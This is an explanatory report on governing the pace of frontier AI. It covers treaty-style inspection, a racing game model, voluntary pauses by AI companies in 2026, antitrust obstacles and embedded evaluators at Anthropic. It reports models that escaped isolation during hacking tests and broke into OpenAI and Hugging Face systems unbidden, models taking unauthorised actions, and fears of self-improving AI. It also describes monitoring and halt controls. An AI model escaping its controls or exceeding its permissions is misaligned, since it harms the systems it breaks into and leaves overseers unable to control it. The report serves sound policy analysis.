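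Research often leaves no comparable physical trace. A chemist who designs a new nerve agent on a computer has broken the treaty, which forbids developing chemical weapons as well as making them. But the chemist hasn't used any chemicals, and can email the design to someone outside the company without affecting any stock record. To find out whether a team is working on a forbidden idea, an inspector may also have to read the team's notes, which are what the company wants to protect.

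Other parts of the system would transfer more easily. A government can require a research company to declare its projects, admit escorted inspectors at short notice and make its staff available for interviews. It can also restrict trade with countries that refuse to join. These rules would still be worth having, but the inspectors would rely much more on people telling them the truth.

Inspections modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are most likely to work for research that needs large amounts of something countable, which is why proposals to copy the CWC for AI focus on chips and computing. Even there, limits would need updating more often than limits on chemicals. A threshold for sarin in grams stays useful for decades because the lethal dose doesn't change. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer resources, so a limit on those resources could be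 too generous within a few years.

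## What happens when a company holds back voluntarily?

A company can hold back before any treaty or inspector requires it to. Molecular biologists paused some of their own research in 1974, and the two leading AI companies held back several times in 2026. The AI pauses were real but short, and each company decided for itself when to start again. How much more companies will hold back depends largely on what each thinks its rivals will do.

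### A race between two companies

Cedar and Dogwood, two invented AI companies, must each choose between racing ahead and holding back. The table shows what each would get, in invented numbers where higher is better.

| | Dogwood holds back | Dogwood races |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar holds back** | 3 each | Cedar 0, Dogwood 4 |
| **Cedar races** | Cedar 4, Dogwood 0 | 1 each |

If Dogwood holds back, Cedar gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Dogwood races, Cedar gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is better for Cedar whatever Dogwood does, and Dogwood can reason the same way. Both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Promises don't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still does better by racing.

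Now suppose inspectors catch a racer with probability p and impose a loss F, such as a fine or a ban on selling the model. The expected loss from racing is pF, so Cedar gets 4 − pF by racing if Dogwood holds back and 1 − pF if Dogwood races. Holding back is better in both cases once pF exceeds 1. This requires a loss above 2 if inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a racer, but above 10, or two and a half times the winner's prize, if they have a 10% chance. A company can't lose more than it has, so large fines can only partly make up for weak inspections.

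Racing may also endanger the racer, since a company in a hurry might lose control of its own model. Suppose this risk lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, and there are no inspectors. If Dogwood holds back, Cedar now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If Dogwood races, Cedar still does better by racing too. Cedar therefore has reason to hold back, even without inspections, if it trusts Dogwood enough to do the same. If Cedar thinks Dogwood will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so Cedar should hold back if q is above one half.

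Even weak inspections help here. If pF is only 0.5, inspections fail in the original game, but in this one they reduce the trust Cedar needs from 50% to 25%. More rivals make this harder. If Cedar has five rivals and is 90% sure that each will hold back, the chance that all five do is only about 59%, assuming their choices are independent.

The game leaves out the possibility that one company's disaster kills everyone, which would lower the payoff of a company that held back as well as the racer's. A company can therefore believe that the race is extremely dangerous and still see little point in leaving it.

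Published models of technology races reach similar conclusions. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes the AI race as a problem in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each company thinks it should defect. The 2019 paper lists changes that would make cooperation more likely. Most of them would change a number in the table, such as by reducing the prize for a company that races alone or the loss for a company that holds back alone.

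*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they would hate to see a rival win. It can also grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Inspections could therefore add to the danger if they show a company that a rival is close behind and make it hurry. Inspectors should report whether a company is complying and reveal as little as possible about its progress.

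### Two cases in biology

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that required stronger barriers for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

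The conditions were favourable because the moratorium lasted about seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and nobody had a product to sell yet. The researchers were also the people most likely to catch whatever they made, so their situation resembled the game in which trust is enough.

Competition soon strained the later rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other laboratories to isolate the rat insulin gene. It used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and later had to destroy the material and repeat the work.

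In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to try to build mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work, a request like Berg's. Natural proteins and DNA use only one of two possible mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade immune systems and natural predators, and spread through people, animals and plants. They thought it would take at least a decade to build one. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

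In 2025, participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar backed the call, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Researchers have found it harder to agree on which earlier steps toward a mirror cell to forbid. Mirror-image molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help produce them, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell.

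Companies lose very little by giving up mirror cells, because none of them sells anything that needs one and the builder would be in as much danger as everyone else. The United States also gave up little when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. These cases show that voluntary restraint can work when the dangerous technology isn't worth much to the people giving it up, but advanced AI is worth a lot to the companies developing it.

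### What AI companies promised

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point about research is reasonable, but a pause could also have given governments time to write rules.

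Some companies wrote policies on when they would stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to halt training if a model's abilities crossed a threshold and the company couldn't be certain of its safety. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while careless ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

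This is the reasoning of a company that expects to be the one with 0 in the table. It isn't foolish, but the old pledge was meant for the moment when competition made stopping painful. An unsigned critique, *The pause Anthropic deleted*, says that the new policy calls for a pause only if Anthropic's leaders judge both that the company is leading the race and that the danger is material. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had valued the old commitments because breaking them was embarrassing. He writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in the new version "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

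OpenAI's policy is conditional in another way. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI has to put adequate safeguards in place before developing it further, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal group recommends which safeguards are adequate, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

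### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI also found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

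OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which it disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI also moved risky work into better isolated systems and extended its automatic monitoring. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm from the monitors is false.

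OpenAI says the delays and costs are great. It estimates that monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could spend that computing power on research, so the temptation to race continues after a pause ends.

Anthropic responded in mid-August, saying it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. But at the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Its models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized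 actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed training and evaluating its most capable models on 1 October. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

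The companies paused to fix a particular problem and meant to resume afterwards, much as an airline grounds its planes after an accident. These pauses fell well short of relinquishment, but they are still useful. Large AI companies can evidently halt important training for weeks and survive, and OpenAI now has a way to stop quickly, which a future inspector could order it to use.

The fixes also came only after models had broken into real systems, which would be too late for an existential risk.

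### Amodei's plan to slow everyone down

Many employees of frontier AI companies want a way to slow the whole industry. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

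On 12 September Amodei published his own plan under a similar title. He had become convinced that AI companies needed to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. If models build better models, which then build even better ones, people may lose the ability to understand or control them, a risk of what is known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, which made him worry that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

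Under Amodei's plan, every frontier company would admit outside evaluators to check that it kept its promises. Anthropic has since admitted them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Admitting evaluators was the only part Anthropic could do alone, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support because they are "legally challenging". He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend).

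According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down. The agreement is encouraging but not very informative, because both companies in the original race game would also agree to mutual restraint, since 3 is better than 1. The difficulty is getting a company to hold back when it can't be sure that its rivals will.

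On 30 November Amodei announced steps Anthropic would take alone, along with principles for legislation. Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, or later if progress on security and alignment isn't good enough by then. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls.

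The company had also assigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These reassignments may matter more than the dates, because engineers working on security aren't building the next model.

Anthropic will try out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

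Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread that weekend. But a company that wants to pause briefly can still cite it as a sign that shareholders may not mind.

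### How much time does this buy?

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, it found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later. Lifland, who wrote up the result, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

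On this estimate, about 94% of the six-week (42-day) delay disappears, mainly because Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving their methods, so the run should go better when it starts than it would have in November.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept applying it to every new model as AI takes over AI research. Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are based on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

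*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the one they have to wait to use.

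The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wants the car to stop, had thought Dario Amodei was offering to slow to about 50 km/h. After reading the 14-day commitment, he revised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

All these forecasts rely on one group's model, and nobody has observed AI fully automating AI research, so the exact numbers are highly uncertain. The explanation for them is more convincing. A pause in one activity causes little delay if the company can move its people and computers to another activity that leads to the same result. Anyone drafting a voluntary or compulsory pause should ask what the company will do in the meantime.

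Even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule, the six weeks will still have done some good if the extra staff make Anthropic's models much harder to steal by January. But Amodei wrote in September about needing an extra year or two, and Anthropic's measures provide far less time than that.

### Can one company set an example?

Amodei supports acting alone because he expects rivals to copy what the company does, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

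In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, grants that Amodei probably means what he says but argues that good intentions give way to commercial ambition. He writes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf mainly disputes the idea that an industry can police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose ruinous fines. He expects evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. The evaluators would earn far less than the staff they check, and many would eventually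 want jobs at the company.

The events of 2026 partly support both men. OpenAI paused in August, and Anthropic disclosed a pause two weeks later. On the day Amodei announced the November delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry. This looks like companies copying each other, although that summer's hacking incidents had frightened all of them and they might have acted anyway. But in February, Anthropic had abandoned its firmest commitment because rivals were moving too fast, which is the situation Karpf warns about.

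Karpf is right that voluntary measures can't replace the law, and Amodei now agrees that frontier companies need binding rules, though they still disagree about how much influence the companies should have over those rules. But voluntary measures can make a law easier to pass. If lawmakers require something a successful company already does, its rivals will struggle to claim that it is impossible.

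Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a different objection, about the race itself. He argues that a company that stays in front to set an example draws others into two races, one towards good practices and another towards superintelligence, and that running both is a bad bargain if the best practices are still inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. This is a strong point. Anthropic could probably give up some of its lead and still have plenty of influence, because its reputation for safety seems to be what attracts recruits.

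### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. American competition law might be an obstacle to such a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as a deal between rivals to limit output. Felstead explains that a court might well put a joint pause in this category, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

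The legal risk depends on how the companies hold back. If Cedar pauses on its own, and Dogwood reads the news and independently does the same, there is no agreement and little to worry about. If they instead sign a contract to stop whenever either company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, a court might condemn it without asking why they signed. They could also each hire the same auditor to run the tests and tell both when to stop. Felstead considers that easier to defend, but Cedar's failed test would still keep Dogwood's product off the market.

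The features that make a pause credible also make it legally dangerous. Cedar needs to know that Dogwood has committed itself, that someone is checking, and that cheating will be penalized. All of this would help a prosecutor prove that the two companies had an agreement and show what was in it.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In 1978 an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient toward an AI pause, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation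 to find out, and it might have to pay triple damages if it lost.

This obstacle may give companies that don't want to slow down a respectable excuse, but it shouldn't stop them from asking for a change in the law. American courts have protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when rivals ask for rules that would limit competition. Cedar and Dogwood can therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory pause, even if they can't safely agree on one in private.

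Federal agencies could help by publishing guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, and several commenters asked them to protect joint safety work. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told them that collaboration in AI can be good for competition and suggested they ask whether a collaboration hurts consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Shared safety tests would probably pass, but a joint pause might not, because it restricts output on purpose. Guidance would also offer only partial protection, because state attorneys general and private parties could still sue.

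Congress could also tell courts to apply the rule of reason to pauses that an independent body monitors, as it did for joint research ventures in 1984. Felstead thinks a law requiring companies to stop at certain thresholds would be cleaner, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also cover a company that refused to join a voluntary pact, and provide the penalty needed in the race game. In June he saw no sign that such a law was coming soon. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down, with very little preparation.

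Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, and he is right to be careful. If Cedar and Dogwood were the two market leaders, they could agree to "pause" whenever a cheaper rival threatened to catch up, or keep their best models back and charge more for the old ones. An exemption should therefore cover only pauses with published triggers, and someone other than the companies should decide when a pause ends. Such an exemption would help American companies restrain each other, but their Chinese competitors could carry on.

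## What can outside evaluators see inside AI companies?

A company that promises to slow down has to convince others that it has. The most direct way is to let outsiders in and let them report what they see. Anthropic did this in 2026 with a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. But the evaluators were not free to publish most of their best evidence.

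### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In the older kind of evaluation, evaluators work mostly from outside the company. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic gave it remote access for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of ability), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

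An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to that of an employee. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), in September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators desks, access badges, and a view of Anthropic's training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their key findings about risks, incidents and practices, and disclose what access Anthropic had refused them.

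Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on these terms. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

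METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This rule is sensible because it makes unreasonable redactions embarrassing for Anthropic.

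METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do give it free tokens for using their models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it for money. That addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill to get access.

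So far this dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because later evidence supported it, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. Five months later Anthropic announced that METR's staff were getting employee-like access, so the company evidently didn't hold the criticism against them.

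Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, has said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Each new evaluator also gives thieves another target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key that worked only for public models, and they later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company could reasonably ask about an evaluator's security before sharing its secrets, just as drug companies worried about what inspectors might take away.

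### What METR learned in eleven weeks

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the best test so far of what this kind of access can achieve. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

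Outside evaluators have seen data that would be worth a great deal to a competitor. A list published by METR, and quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on "well-specified" tasks, meaning those a computer program or a language model can grade, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and progress on messier work might be slower.

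The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

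This uncertainty would make a speed limit on AI development hard to verify. Suppose the companies had agreed to improve their models no faster than 1.5 times the old rate. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, METR could have said, without much confidence, that the company was probably breaking the limit.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. It also found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's staff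 disagreed about some of this.

Access to Anthropic's unreleased models mattered because their scores make it untenable to argue that one model was a big jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could make that argument.

The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up of more than twofold was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor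 of 1.97.

Anthropic's public statement was literally true, and an inspector who only compared it with the company's records would have passed it. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Companies are more likely to mislead people through this kind of careful wording than through outright lies, and an outsider needs time and background knowledge to notice it.

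In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic kept back

METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

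The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other researchers might have interpreted it differently, but they can't check the redacted parts.

Anthropic seems to have had more power over this assessment than its October announcement suggests. METR says the company could redact any non-public information, not just a few categories agreed in advance. METR began work two months before the announcement, so the assessment may have come under an older agreement. If so, future assessments should contain more of the evidence.

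A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and found the company's redactions justified on balance. The new subject was harder to discuss in public because evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models, and why, is much closer to its trade secrets than evidence about whether a model behaves badly.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White said the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded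 that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing the missing pages would make the race worse if they explain how to build better models faster. But secrecy also benefits Anthropic's shareholders, and the public can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

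The argument is also a much weaker reason not to show the report to a few people in confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic, could read the full version and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Under managed access, the hosts of an inspection at a chemical plant would have had to offer some alternative, but Anthropic had no such duty to Parliament. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if they were necessary to get any report, but he wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

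### What other companies allow

METR has seen inside other companies too, usually for a narrower purpose. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on risk in the spring of 2026. The companies also gave it private information, such as how their own staff were using the models. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has tried out risk assessments.

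OpenAI has allowed some closer inspections. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. METR also investigated how OpenAI's models behaved when they hacked Hugging Face. These inspections covered one system and one accident, whereas the team at Anthropic could ask about the company's research as a whole.

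OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk backed the plan. But METR's list of partners includes neither Musk's AI company, xAI, nor his rocket company, SpaceX, with which xAI has merged.

Governments also test models before release, and they too have depended on the companies' consent. A company lets officials try an unreleased model, and the officials check it for dangerous abilities such as hacking or knowledge of biological weapons. American and British government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in this way in late 2024. White's letter says that Anthropic still works with the British institute on the safety and security of its models.

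Government testers have an advantage over METR because they can consult colleagues with secret knowledge of weapons. But a test of a finished model shows little about how fast the company is developing the next one. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company can also release the model whatever the testers think of it.

### The White House accord

President Trump has tried to get all the leading American companies to accept some outside checking, without passing a law. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

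1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

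The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

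At first the accord had no dates either. The companies agreed on some in December, at a meeting with the government's AI task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The White House now names SpaceX among the six companies, in place of xAI.

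These deadlines are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also arrive up to a month before the companies must have any standards to audit. Each company will then write its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company was meeting them even if they were far too low.

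Huang opposes slowing down, so Nvidia's signature is another sign that the accord requires little. Still, six powerful companies have now accepted in writing that an outsider should check their safety controls. It will be harder for them to argue later that outside checks are impossible or would ruin them.

### How the arrangements compare with a treaty inspection

The table sets Anthropic's evaluators and the accord's auditors beside a routine inspection of a chemical plant.

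| | Evaluators at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord | Chemical weapons inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right of entry** | The company's invitation | The company's promise to hire an auditor | National law, which carries out a treaty |
| **Who chooses them** | Anthropic | Each company | The international inspectorate, though a government can reject individuals in advance |
| **Scope** | Wide access to data, tools and staff | Whether the company's safety controls work | Declared chemicals and the plant that handles them |
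| **Publication** | The evaluator publishes, after redactions | The auditor reports to a board committee | A confidential report goes to the government and the inspectorate |
| **Consequences** | Bad publicity | The committee should see that problems are fixed | A corrected declaration, or in serious cases action by other governments |

Anthropic's arrangement informs the public better than the treaty does. Anyone can read METR's complaints about Anthropic's survey, whereas inspectors' reports on individual chemical plants are not made public. Despite the redactions, people outside Anthropic learned from METR that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

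The choice of inspector is more worrying. Anthropic picked an evaluator with a record of criticising it, but a less scrupulous company could pick a lenient one and still satisfy the accord. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests requiring evaluators to publish their evidence and methods. Other scientists could then judge the quality of their work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

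Cotra, who works at METR, also questions whether AI evaluators should copy inspectors at all. Unlike a chemical plant's declarations, AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their models are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and to publish as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share in private. Scientists who don't profit from faster progress could also help set the standards.

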